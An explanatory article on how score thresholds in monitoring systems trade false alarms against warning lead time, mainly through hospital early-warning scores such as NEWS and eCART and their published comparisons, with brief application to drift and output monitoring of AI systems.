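# Alert specificity and warning lead time in monitoring systems

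## How a score and a threshold produce a warning

A monitoring system warns people of a problem while it is still developing. It takes measurements at intervals, combines them into a number (the score) and compares the score with a cut-off its designers chose beforehand (the threshold). When the score first crosses the threshold, the system raises an alert, or alarm, and someone is supposed to respond. Hospitals use such systems to monitor ward patients, engineers use them to monitor machinery, and companies that deploy AI models can use them to monitor the models' inputs and outputs.

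A lower threshold usually triggers the alert earlier, because a worsening score passes 5 before it passes 7, but it also produces more false alarms. Hospital early-warning scores illustrate this well because some can be added up by hand and hospitals record what happens to the patient afterwards.

### The National Early Warning Score

The health service in England recommends the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, for adult patients. The Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body for doctors, launched the score in 2012 and set out the revised rules in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). A nurse takes six measurements that wards already record: breathing rate, blood oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure (the upper of the two usual figures), pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each measurement adds 0 to 3 points, depending on how far it is from the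 healthy range. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more points, so the total ranges from 0 to 20.

A breathing rate of 12 to 20 breaths a minute, for example, scores 0, a rate of 21 to 24 scores 2, and a rate of 25 or more, or 8 or less, scores 3. An alert patient with a normal temperature (0 points for both) might breathe 22 times a minute (2) and have an oxygen saturation of 95% on ordinary air (1), a systolic pressure of 108 (1) and a pulse of 96 (1). The total is 5, although no single reading is extreme. The main idea of the method is to add up mild abnormalities. A patient can reach 12 points without scoring 3 on anything, and a rule based only on extreme single readings would miss that patient.

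The two most important thresholds are totals of 5 and 7. At 5 or more, the nurse must immediately inform the medical team and request an urgent assessment by a clinician competent to treat acutely ill patients. At 7 or more, a team with critical-care skills must carry out an emergency assessment, and will usually move the patient to a unit with closer care. A score of 3 on any one measurement also calls for an urgent review by a ward doctor. The College ranks this below a total of 5 because experience showed that a single extreme reading is a much less specific predictor of a bad outcome.

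The group that developed NEWS set the thresholds of 5 for an urgent response and 7 for an emergency one after looking at how often alerts would occur at each total and how well the score predicted deaths in hospital compared with rival scores. A score that triggered too readily would have overwhelmed hospitals and, in the Royal College of Physicians' words, "justifiably fallen into disrepute", while one that triggered too rarely would have missed the chance to treat patients early. The thresholds are therefore partly a judgement about how much work a hospital can take on. Patients' risk of death rises with the score, but without a sharp boundary at 7. In figures the College reproduces for 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 5.5% of those with a first score of 0 to 4 died within 30 days, against 11.3% at 5 or 6, 13.3% at 7 or 8, and 27.6% at 9 or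 above.

The 2017 revision, NEWS2, kept the same two thresholds. It added a separate oxygen scale for patients whose lungs do not clear carbon dioxide properly, and it gave 3 points for new confusion. Researchers still often test the original version.

Other scores are calculated by computer. eCART uses a large set of decision trees to combine 97 variables, including laboratory results and recent trends, into a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of death or transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, 2025). The Epic Deterioration Index, which Epic Systems supplies with its health-records software, uses a regression model to turn 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for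 Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, 2024). Someone must still choose the threshold at which either score triggers a warning.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Judging an alert requires an event that it was supposed to predict. Studies of ward patients commonly count either death on the ward or transfer to intensive care as "deterioration". In an invented example, a hospital monitors 1,000 patients, and 50 of them deteriorate.

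| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alert | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of everyone monitored who has the event, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of events that the monitor caught, 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-events that raised no alert, 760 out of 950, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the specificity, or 20%. Positive predictive value, or PPV (called precision in machine learning), is the share of alerts that were correct, 40 out of 230, or about 17%.

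The monitor classifies four out of five patients correctly in each group, yet more than four in five alerts are false. This happens because patients who stay well outnumber the others by 19 to 1, so a fifth of the large group is many more patients than four fifths of the small one. With the same sensitivity and specificity and a rarer event, PPV would be even lower.

The table counts patients, so a patient with one alert counts the same as a patient with twenty. Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues (2021), in *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices*, call this patient-level evaluation and point out that it doesn't show how many alerts the staff had to deal with. If the table instead counted each set of readings, or each day in hospital, every percentage above might change, including the base rate.

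The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a score's performance across all possible thresholds. To calculate it, one plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each threshold and measures the area under the resulting curve. This area is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated above a randomly chosen one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven studies of the Epic Deterioration Index and found an AUROC of 0.79, so the index would rank such a pair correctly about 79 times in 100.

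The AUROC, also called the C-statistic, does not account for the base rate. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) object to it for this reason in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*. They put deterioration at 0.02 per patient-day, which is rare enough that a score with a respectable AUROC can perform poorly on a ward.

Nor does the AUROC, or anything in the table, directly measure how much warning the staff got. An alert a week before a cardiac arrest and an alert a few seconds before it can both land in the top left cell. Two further terms deal with this. Lead time is the time from the first valid alert to the event, and it is negative if the alert comes afterwards. The prediction horizon is the period after an alert within which the event must occur for the alert to count as correct, often 24 hours in the hospital studies. (The words are not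 used consistently. Gadhoumi and colleagues reserve "lead time" for the minimum time that staff need before the event if they are to do any good, and treat an alert inside that minimum as too late.)

### Two patients and two thresholds

Here are NEWS totals for two invented patients on the same ward, one total for each hour of the day.

| Time | 08:00 | 09:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 | 12:00 | 13:00 | 14:00 | 15:00 | 16:00 | 17:00 |
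|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Patient B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

At 18:00 doctors transfer patient A to intensive care. Patient B recovers on the ward.

With a threshold of 5, the system produces an alert for patient A at 11:00, seven hours before the transfer, and a false alert for patient B at 12:00. Raising the threshold to 7 prevents the false alert but delays patient A's alert by four hours, to 15:00, which leaves three hours before the transfer.

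At a threshold of 5, sensitivity is 100% (one event, one alert), specificity is 0% and PPV is 50%. At 7, all three are 100%. By these measures 7 is the better threshold, but they don't reflect the four lost hours. The AUROC doesn't reflect them either. Patient A's highest total is 8 and patient B's is 5, so the score ranks the pair perfectly whichever threshold the hospital adopts.

A threshold of 6 would have given five hours of warning and no false alert here, but nobody could have known that without seeing both charts first. On a full ward, some patients who recover will peak at 6 or 7, and some who deteriorate will never reach 7, so a threshold of 7 reduces sensitivity as well as warning time.

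The prediction horizon can also change whether an alert counts as correct. Patient A's alert at 11:00 came seven hours before the transfer, so it is correct under a 24-hour horizon but false under a six-hour one. If only the first alert counts, the six-hour horizon also makes patient A a missed event.

Calling patient B's alert "false" may also be too harsh. The chart alone doesn't show why the score fell. Perhaps it fell because the doctor who came at noon found an infection and started treatment. The alert would then have served its purpose, but the table would still count it as an error.

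Hourly totals are a simplification. The Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) requires readings only every four to six hours while the total is between 1 and 4, at least hourly readings from 5, and continuous monitoring from 7. If the nurse reads both patients at 08:00 and 12:00, patient A's alert comes at noon and the lead time falls from seven hours to six. If the second reading is at 14:00, the lead time falls to four hours, and patient B's brief peak goes unmeasured, so there is no false alert. Both lead time and false alerts therefore depend on how often the system measures as well as on the threshold.

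On real wards, the lower threshold also gives an earlier warning, and the gap is wider. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six hospital scores in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* and found that NEWS had a median lead time of 31 hours at a threshold of 5 and 8 hours at a threshold of 7. In the records of 21 hospitals, Churpek and colleagues found medians of 17 and 3 hours at the same thresholds. The medians differ a good deal between the two studies, which is a reason to be cautious about quoting any lead time as a fixed property of a score.

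### Alerts on AI systems

People who run AI models also have to choose thresholds, and two kinds of alarm matter here. The first monitors the model's inputs. A model learns from data gathered at a particular time and place, and afterwards the inputs may change, or the relation between the inputs and the right answers may change. Either change is called drift. Hospital prediction models are exposed to drift too, and Patel and colleagues note that the performance of such tools shifts between hospitals and over the years. A drift alarm scores how far recent data differ from earlier data and goes off when the difference passes a threshold. The second kind of alarm monitors what the model produces. It may score a chatbot's answer while the model is still generating it, or the run of an agent, an AI system that works through a task by taking a series of actions, such as executing commands or editing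 files. The alarm is meant to go off when the answer is turning harmful or the run is heading for failure, preferably while someone can still stop it.

The chain from measurement to response is the same for a model as on the ward, but the means of checking it may differ. A hospital has a definite number of patients, an event that happens to a few in every hundred, and a recorded time for each event. Even that time is a stand-in, since it marks when the patient left the ward, not when the body began to fail. With drift, there may be no single moment at which the data changed, and the change may never harm the model's answers. A seriously harmful output may be far rarer than a transfer to intensive care, and if nobody reviews the output, nobody learns whether the alert was right. It is therefore unclear whether sensitivity, specificity and lead time, calculated the way hospitals calculate them,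 can still tell a good alarm from a bad one.

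## Six hospital scores compared at the same sensitivity

Raising the threshold of a single score reduces false alarms but shortens the warning. The effect of switching to a more accurate score, set to catch the same share of deteriorating patients, is less obvious. The new score might raise fewer false alarms and also warn earlier, or it might be right more often because it reacts only once the patient is plainly ill. Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on the same patients, and whether the more accurate scores warned earlier depends on how the scores are matched.

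### How the researchers set up the comparison

The study covered 362,926 adult admissions to general wards at seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System, in the north-eastern United States, between March 2019 and November 2023. In 16,693 of these admissions (4.6%), the patient died on the ward or went straight from the ward to intensive care.

The comparison covered NEWS, NEWS2, eCART, the Epic Deterioration Index, the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) and the Rothman Index. MEWS is an older points system that staff can add up by hand. The Rothman Index is a commercial computer score that falls as a patient gets sicker, so a lower threshold is stricter.

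The Epic index produced values more often than the other five scores, so each time it gave a value, the researchers paired that value with the latest one from each of the others. Each of these moments is called a "reading" below. A reading past the threshold counted as correct if the patient deteriorated within the next 24 hours. Some patients stay for weeks and have far more readings than others, so the researchers drew one reading at random from each admission and repeated the draw 100 times.

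In this design, sensitivity is the share of readings from the 24 hours before an event that were past the threshold. The published percentages imply that about 1.1% of all readings fell in that period, compared with 4.6% of admissions that ended in deterioration, because a patient who deteriorates during a long stay spends most of it outside the final 24 hours. With so few readings in that period, every score has a low positive predictive value.

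To measure lead time, the researchers again used whole admissions. They counted from the first alert of the ward stay, however early, and entered 0 hours for every event the score missed.

### Why sensitivity has to be fixed first

High specificity alone proves little, since a monitor that never raises an alert has a specificity of 100%. In the hospital data, NEWS at a threshold of 7 has a higher specificity than eCART at a threshold of 94 (98.5% versus 97.2%) because its threshold is so high that it misses more of the readings that preceded an event. NEWS flagged 31.5% of those readings, and eCART flagged 52.2%.

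This mistake is easy to make with published studies because each one uses its own threshold. The review by Patel and colleagues lists results for the Epic index at thresholds of 41, 54, 60 and 69, with sensitivities between 24% and 50% and specificities between 80% and 98%. Part of the spread in specificity comes from the choice of threshold, and part from the choice of patients, since the study at 69 included only people with COVID-19.

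To compare the scores fairly, researchers first adjust the thresholds so that every score catches the same share of events, then count false alarms. Edelson and colleagues used NEWS as the reference because it is public and already has two agreed thresholds. It also has only whole-number values, so it is easier to match a finer score to NEWS than the reverse. For the lower threshold, they chose the value of each score whose sensitivity was closest to that of NEWS at 5. For the upper threshold, they chose the value whose specificity was closest to that of NEWS at 7. They preferred this to fixed targets, such as the minimum sensitivity of 50% that another group had proposed, because NEWS might not meet an arbitrary target.

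### The more specific score warned later

At the lower threshold the six scores compare as follows. The first three percentages count readings. The share of events caught counts admissions.

| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Events caught | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 52.2% | 97.2% | 17.3% | 83.8% | 22 hours |
| NEWS, 5 | 51.5% | 94.5% | 9.5% | 84.2% | 31 hours |
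| NEWS2, 6 | 50.1% | 94.2% | 8.7% | 82.2% | 28 hours |
| MEWS, 3 | 43.7% | 94.6% | 8.2% | 82.6% | 26 hours |
| Rothman Index, 41 | 51.2% | 92.3% | 6.9% | 70.7% | 20 hours |
| Epic index, 41 | 50.7% | 91.5% | 6.3% | 82.0% | 31 hours |

eCART raised about five false alerts for each correct one, NEWS between nine and ten, and the Epic index about fifteen. A hospital that used eCART instead of NEWS would have had alerts on 41,540 fewer admissions and missed 66 more events, out of almost 17,000. That is a large saving for a very small loss of detection. But half of the deteriorating patients would have had 22 hours of warning or less, where NEWS gave a median of 31.

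eCART missed 16.2% of events and NEWS missed 15.8%, so both medians include almost the same share of zeros for missed events, and those zeros don't explain this nine-hour gap. There is also a gap among the events with the least warning. A quarter of events had a lead time of 2 hours or less with eCART, and of 4 hours or less with NEWS.

Edelson and colleagues note that the ideal lead time is unknown, but they cite earlier work suggesting that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration. By that measure, 22 hours of warning is ample but 2 hours is not. Only trials of alerts in use can show how the difference affects patients.

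Part of the gap comes from how the two quantities are defined. The prediction horizon is 24 hours, but lead time has no limit. NEWS had a median lead time of 31 hours, so in more than half of all events, the reading from which lead time was measured came more than 24 hours before the event. That reading lengthened the lead time of NEWS but also counted against its specificity. With eCART, whose median is below 24 hours, this happened in fewer than half of the events. The effect on specificity can't be large, though, since about 88% of the admissions in which NEWS raised an alert had no event at all. An alert several days before an event may also be unrelated to it, because a score that alerts often will sometimes do so before an event by chance.

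MEWS could not be matched closely to the other scores' sensitivity because it moves in whole points over a short range. Its closest available threshold flagged only 43.7% of the readings that preceded an event. At that threshold, its specificity of 94.6% is slightly higher than that of NEWS, and its PPV of 8.2% is higher than that of the Epic and Rothman indices. Edelson and colleagues warn that the PPV may be misleading because of this mismatch in sensitivity.

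### The Rothman Index and the limits of matching by reading

The Rothman Index has the second-lowest specificity of the six scores but the shortest lead time, 20 hours. If lower specificity alone led to earlier warnings, it should have warned about as early as the Epic index. AUROC doesn't explain the short lead time either, since the Rothman Index (0.828) and NEWS (0.829) are nearly equal on that measure, and NEWS had a median lead time 11 hours longer.

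The unit of matching may explain much of this. The researchers matched the scores on sensitivity per reading, which did not equalise the share of patients caught. Suppose two patients each have ten readings in the day before they deteriorate. One score flags five readings from each patient, and another flags all ten from the first patient and none from the second. Both scores have flagged 10 of the 20 readings, a sensitivity of 50%, but the first has caught both patients and the second only one.

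The Rothman Index resembles the second score. It flagged a larger share of readings than NEWS (8.2% against 6.0%) but raised alerts in a smaller share of admissions (21.0% against 31.8%), so its alerts were concentrated in fewer patients. It caught 70.7% of the events, while the other five scores caught between 82.0% and 84.2%. The 29.3% it missed counted as lead times of zero, which lowered its median. To catch as many patients as the others, it would have needed a looser threshold, which would have lengthened its warnings and added false alarms. The published figures don't show how much longer its median lead time would then have been.

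The Rothman Index is therefore a poor counterexample, but there is also limited evidence for the pattern it seems to break, that more specific scores warn later. eCART is the only score of the six that is clearly more specific than the rest. Among the others, lower specificity did not reliably come with a longer lead time. The Epic index was three percentage points less specific than NEWS but had the same median lead time, so hospitals would have had more false alarms without typically getting earlier warnings. The comparison supports only the modest claim that eCART was much more specific than NEWS and the Epic index, and warned later than both, at practically the same sensitivity.

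### At the same specificity, the order reverses

The results at the upper threshold, where the researchers matched specificity, look like the opposite finding.

| Score and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Events caught | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 97 | 42.5% | 98.4% | 23.3% | 76.1% | 11 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 31.5% | 98.5% | 19.1% | 67.3% | 8 hours |
| NEWS2, 8 | 30.5% | 98.2% | 15.8% | 65.4% | 6 hours |
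| MEWS, 4 | 27.6% | 98.5% | 16.9% | 64.9% | 5 hours |
| Epic index, 54 | 24.2% | 98.4% | 14.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour |
| Rothman Index, 24 | 27.9% | 98.4% | 16.6% | 47.5% | 0 hours |

eCART now has the longest median lead time, and the Epic index, which had tied for the longest at the lower threshold, has dropped to one hour. Every score lost time when its threshold became stricter, but they lost very different amounts. eCART went from 22 hours to 11, NEWS from 31 to 8, and the Epic index from 31 to 1.

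eCART's greater accuracy means fewer false alarms when sensitivity is held equal and more events caught when specificity is held equal. In the second comparison, eCART caught 1,473 more events than NEWS at the upper threshold, with alerts in 4,809 fewer admissions. Each extra event caught has a positive lead time instead of a lead time of zero.

Those zeros largely determine the order in the table. The scores fall in the same order by median lead time, from 11 hours to 0, as by share of events caught, from 76.1% to 47.5%. The Rothman Index missed 52.5% of the events, so more than half of its lead times are zeros, and its median would be zero however early it caught the other events.

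According to the published quartiles, the Rothman Index gave a lead time of 42 hours or more for a quarter of all events. It caught only 47.5% of events, so that quarter makes up more than half of the ones it caught. The median lead time among patients it flagged before they deteriorated was therefore at least 42 hours, although the headline figure is 0.

The one-hour median of the Epic index needs the same care. The index gave no alert for 46.3% of the deteriorating patients, and only about 4% had an alert that came with roughly an hour or less to spare. Edelson and colleagues correctly write that in over half of the deteriorations the index would have left an hour or less to intervene, but a reader could easily take this to mean that Epic's alerts come late, when the main problem is that so many patients have no alert.

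Entering zeros is still defensible. A patient who triggers no alert gets no warning, and a median that includes such patients describes what a hospital can expect for a typical deterioration. Leaving out missed events would have favored scores that miss difficult cases, and the Rothman Index might have ranked near the top despite missing more than half of the events. But a median with zeros mixes how often a score warns with how early it warns, and readers can separate the two only if the scores catch similar shares of patients. At the lower threshold, the shares are similar for every score except the Rothman Index, and at the upper threshold they are similar only for NEWS, NEWS2 and MEWS.

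At the upper threshold, the published figures don't show whether eCART or NEWS typically gave the longer warning for the events it caught. eCART's 11-hour figure is longer than the warning for about a third of the events it caught, and NEWS's 8-hour figure is longer than the warning for only about a quarter of the events it caught.

### Who ran the study, and what a look back at records can show

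Edelson and colleagues disclose that two of them have a financial interest in eCART, the best-performing score. Dana Edelson holds equity in AgileMD, the company that obtained regulatory clearance for eCART, and Edelson and Matthew Churpek have a patent on the score for which the University of Chicago pays royalties. The other authors reported no conflicts. The US National Institutes of Health supported the work with a grant but had no part in the design or analysis.

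The summary is more favourable to eCART than the tables, which show, for example, that its lead time was shorter at the lower threshold. According to the summary, eCART identified more deteriorating patients with fewer false alarms and enough time to intervene. Compared with NEWS, this is true at the upper threshold, but at the lower one eCART identified slightly fewer of these patients.

The design also treated the scores unequally. The Epic and Rothman values came from the hospitals' live systems, while the researchers later used stored records to calculate eCART and the three scores that can be added up by hand. Stored records can be cleaner because staff correct errors and backdate late entries to the time of measurement. Churpek and colleagues measured this advantage for eCART in 162,335 admissions, where its AUROC was 0.825 when calculated afterwards and 0.817 when calculated live.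 An advantage of that size would explain only a small part of eCART's lead in the six-score comparison, which was 0.087 over the Epic index and 0.066 over NEWS.

Staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores while treating patients, which is a harder problem. An alert that led to successful treatment would count as false, as patient B's might have. But an alert that prompted a transfer to intensive care that would not otherwise have happened would count as correct, so the bias could be in either direction. At four of the seven hospitals, nurses on rapid-response teams (staff who come to the ward when a patient deteriorates) received alerts on mobile devices. Edelson and colleagues are somewhat reassured by similar results at hospitals with and without these alerts. The figures support them on the main point, since eCART had the highest AUROC at all seven hospitals and its lead over the Epic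 index was no larger at those with mobile alerts.

The ranking of the other scores is less certain. Two earlier academic evaluations, at the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, appeared to find the Epic index better than NEWS, but the studies defined deterioration differently. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to a rapid-response team as deterioration. Edelson and colleagues suggest this could explain its result, because clinicians may have made those calls after seeing a high Epic score.

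The records also cannot show whether any of the alerts gave staff new information. If a nurse was already worried about a patient 31 hours before the transfer, the lead time measured from the NEWS alert overstates what the score contributed.

### Two later comparisons

The larger of the two later studies, by Churpek and colleagues, analysed 1.77 million past admissions to 21 hospitals. It also found that the more precise score gave less warning, but by one hour instead of nine. At nearly equal sensitivity, eCART (51.8%) had a PPV of 9.0% and a median lead time of 16 hours, while NEWS (49.7%) had a PPV of 5.4% and a median lead time of 17 hours. At the stricter thresholds, the order of lead times reversed here too, with 5 hours for eCART and 3 for NEWS.

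This is weak confirmation. Four of the researchers had also worked on the six-score comparison, and the hospitals included a group in Connecticut and Rhode Island that appears to be Yale's. The main analysis also differed by using every reading instead of one from each admission. Still, the gap shrank in a far larger set of hospitals, so eCART's specificity does not necessarily come with nine hours less warning.

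In a second comparison, a separate team in England tested a new score against NEWS2 at a hospital in Wigan (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026, *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*). Their model recalculates a patient's risk as new measurements arrive and accounts for the trend over the previous 12 hours. It issues amber alerts and, at a stricter threshold, red alerts. In the test period, with 2,625 patients and 86 events, 60% of the red alerts were correct, compared with 16% of NEWS2 alerts at a score of 7 or above.

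That contrast is between unequal sensitivities, 14% for the red alert and 38% for NEWS2. The same results allow a fairer comparison between the amber alert, which had a sensitivity of 20% and a PPV of 45%, and NEWS2 at a threshold of 9, which had a sensitivity of 18% and a PPV of 23%. So the new model was about twice as precise at roughly equal sensitivity. When the team extended the test to September 2025, the PPV fell to 29% for the amber alert and 39% for the red alert, but both remained higher than the PPV of NEWS2 at a threshold of 7, which fell to 11%.

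In the Wigan results, as in Edelson's at matched sensitivity, more precise alerts came later. Of the alerts that were eventually followed by an event, 82% of red alerts and 74% of amber alerts came within 24 hours of it, compared with 43% for NEWS2 at 7. But the researchers did not report the timing of NEWS2 at 9, so there is no matched comparison of warning time. They also counted every alert, including repeats, whereas Edelson and colleagues counted only the first.

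In the Wigan study, Joshi and colleagues present the closeness of their alerts to the event as a strength. They object that a patient with a chronically fast but stable breathing rate can trigger NEWS2 repeatedly, and that such an alert is useless when it comes days before an unrelated decline. In the Yale study, Edelson and colleagues treat early alerts as a benefit because they count the hours before an event as time in which staff could intervene.

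## False alarms, alert burden and base rates

The number of false alarms a score seems to raise depends heavily on the unit counted. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, NEWS at a threshold of 5 has a specificity of about 95% with one unit and about 71% with another, in the same patients.

### Specificity per reading and per admission

The higher figure is based on readings, but someone who has to staff a ward may want to know how many patients will trigger an alert during their stay and never deteriorate.

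Specificity per admission can be calculated from the published counts. Of the 362,926 admissions, 346,233 ended without deterioration. NEWS raised an alert in 115,301 admissions, and 14,055 of those patients deteriorated, so the other 101,246 admissions had only false alerts. That is 29.2% of the admissions without deterioration, which gives a specificity of 70.8%. The same calculation for eCART gives 59,772 admissions with false alerts and a specificity of 82.7%.

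| Score and threshold | Specificity per reading | Specificity per admission | PPV per reading | PPV per admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 94 | 97.2% | 82.7% | 17.3% | 19.0% |
| MEWS, 3 | 94.6% | 66.0% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| NEWS, 5 | 94.5% | 70.8% | 9.5% | 12.2% |
| NEWS2, 6 | 94.2% | 73.0% | 8.7% | 12.8% |
| Rothman Index, 41 | 92.3% | 81.4% | 6.9% | 15.5% |
| Epic index, 41 | 91.5% | 68.9% | 6.3% | 11.3% |

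The ranking also changes when the unit is the admission rather than the reading. MEWS ranks second by reading but last by admission, where it raised alerts for 16,271 more patients than NEWS and caught slightly fewer events. The Rothman Index, whose alerts were concentrated in fewer patients, rises from fifth to second, almost level with eCART. But it also caught fewer of the patients who deteriorated, so the comparison isn't fair.

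Specificity per patient, the share of stable patients who never trigger an alert, depends on how false alarms are spread across patients. In a hypothetical ward, ten stable patients each have 24 hourly readings, and 18 of the 240 readings are above the alert threshold, so the specificity per reading is 92.5%. The specificity per patient is 90% if all 18 high readings belong to one patient, but only 10% if nine patients have two each.

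For every score in the table, PPV is higher per admission than per reading, although specificity is lower. This is partly because the base rate is about four times as high for admissions as for readings, and partly because an alert several days before the event counts as correct per admission but as a false alarm per reading. A specificity quoted without its unit and base rate is therefore a poor guide to how often staff will find a sick patient when they respond to an alert.

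To measure how often alerts interrupt someone, which neither unit does, one can count alert episodes, treating an unbroken run of readings above the threshold as one alert. Joshi and colleagues' patient with chronically fast breathing might have 18 high readings in a day but only one or two episodes. Staff would still be interrupted 18 times if they received a new message for each reading. One can also count patient-days, where a patient counts once for each day with at least one alert. This suits staffing decisions but hides repeated alerts within a day.

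Studies also differ in what they count as a missed event. The Wigan study counted an alert 12 to 24 hours before the event as correct, but it counted a score below the threshold as a miss only in the last 12 hours. Joshi and colleagues applied this rule to both their model and NEWS2, so it doesn't obviously favour either, but it makes the sensitivities hard to compare with those from Yale.

### How repeated checks add up

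Specificity is lower per admission than per reading because each reading is another chance of a false alarm. If every reading has a false-alarm rate f and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n readings is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The median stay in the Yale study was 96 hours, or 24 readings at one every four hours. With NEWS's false-alarm rate of 5.5% per reading, the formula gives a 74% chance of at least one false alarm during a stay of that length.

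The actual share across all stays was 29%. The errors were far from independent, because a patient whose score is 5 now will probably have a similar score in four hours. False alarms therefore cluster in the same people, so fewer patients have false alerts but some have many.

At a given false-alarm rate, a system that checks for problems more often produces more false alarms. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested 11 detectors of simulated cyberattacks on a simulated chemical process and on a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Both supply data every 30 seconds, so a detector that decides on every sample makes 2,880 decisions a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and 1% produces about 29.

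With a specificity of 99.9% per check, only about one day in 18 would pass without a false alarm if the errors were independent, so specificity counted by the day would be about 6%. In practice, several false alarms may come in a row and amount to one interruption, which leaves more days without any.

Blakely set the false-alarm budget, the highest false-alarm rate allowed, at 0.1% before seeing any results. A control room can choose a budget its staff can handle by working backwards from the number of decisions made each day. The same budget can produce different workloads because some detectors score a whole window of samples at once and so produce fewer scores. One such detector produced about a twentieth as many scores as a detector that scores each sample. At 0.1%, it would raise a false alarm about once a week, compared with three times a day for the sample-by-sample detector.

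### Setting the threshold by workload

Hospitals can also set the alert threshold based on how many alerts staff can handle. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, did this with the records of 48,790 admissions to a 708-bed hospital in South Korea. The outcomes were 524 unplanned transfers to intensive care and 182 cardiac arrests. They compared NEWS and MEWS with VC-MAES, a deep-learning score from 0 to 100 that estimates the risk of either outcome in the next six hours.

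The researchers treated 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days as a manageable load, based on three earlier studies. They counted at most one alarm per patient per day and calculated the alarm rate at every possible threshold. VC-MAES stayed within the range at thresholds from 23 to 39, NEWS at 6 to 8, and MEWS only at 4. Among these thresholds, they looked for the highest sensitivity with a specificity above 95%, and chose 29 for VC-MAES, 7 for NEWS and 4 for MEWS.

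| Score and threshold | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Mean time from first alert to event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC-MAES, 29 | 6.4 | 58.5% | 95.3% | 2.9% | 219 minutes |
| NEWS, 7 | 6.3 | 37.8% | 95.1% | 0.9% | 241.5 minutes |
| MEWS, 4 | 5.2 | 30.5% | 96.9% | 1.1% | 223.4 minutes |

On a ward with 30 patients, 6.4 alarms per 100 patient-days means about two a day. Sensitivity, specificity and PPV in this table are calculated from individual time-points, so they use a different unit from the alarm rate.

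Common statistical methods would have given very different thresholds. Youden's index gives the threshold at which sensitivity plus specificity is highest. It weights a percentage point of each equally, although a point of specificity covers far more time-points when events are rare. The resulting threshold was 15 for VC-MAES, with 19.2 alarms per 100 patient-days, and 2 for MEWS, with 37.6. The F1 score is an average of PPV and sensitivity that is low if either is low. It gave a threshold of 60 for VC-MAES, with only 0.7 alarms per 100 patient-days but a sensitivity of 19.4%. The workload method is more useful than either because it gives an alarm rate that a ward can staff.

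Raising the VC-MAES alert threshold from 15 to 29 cut the alarms by two thirds, but it also shortened the mean warning time from 255 to 219 minutes and reduced sensitivity from 78.3% to 58.5%.

NEWS's average lead time was 22 minutes longer than VC-MAES's, but the average leaves out events with no alert, and NEWS flagged a much smaller share of the time-points before events. The difference therefore does not show that NEWS warns earlier at equal accuracy. Counting missed events as zero lead time, as the Yale study did, could give VC-MAES the longer average.

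The workloads are also less closely matched than they look, because each score's figures cover only the time-points where it had enough data. At the time-points all three scores shared, VC-MAES had a sensitivity of 52.4%, compared with 22.7% for NEWS, but it raised 9.67 alarms per 100 patient-days, compared with 7.07. Some of the gain in sensitivity therefore came with more alarms. The researchers developed VC-MAES themselves, and several work for the company AITRICS. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the thresholds improve care.

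### How the base rate determines PPV

VC-MAES has a specificity of 95.3% and a PPV of 2.9%, and the reason is the low base rate. Bayes' rule gives the exact relation:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are events with an alert. The denominator adds the share that are non-events with an alert, which gives the share of all cases with an alert.

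eCART at its lower threshold had a sensitivity of 52.2% and a specificity of 97.2%, and about 1.11% of readings came in the 24 hours before an event. Out of 10,000 readings, 111 would then precede an event, and eCART would flag 58 of them. It would also flag 2.8% of the other 9,889, or 277. Of the 335 alerts, 58 are correct, which is 17.3%.

The next table shows progressively rarer events, with eCART's sensitivity and specificity held constant. The last column gives the specificity needed to keep PPV at 17.3%.

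| Base rate | Correct alerts per million readings | False alerts per million readings | PPV | Specificity needed for a PPV of 17.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11% | 5,800 | 27,700 | 17.3% | 97.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 52 | 28,000 | 0.19% | 99.975% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 28,000 | 0.002% | 99.99975% |

As events become rarer, the number of correct alerts falls toward zero, but the number of false alerts hardly changes because almost all readings are non-events in every row. At 1 in 10,000, staff would respond to about 540 alerts for each correct one. At 1 in a million, a rate that might apply to some harmful outputs of AI services, they would respond to more than 50,000.

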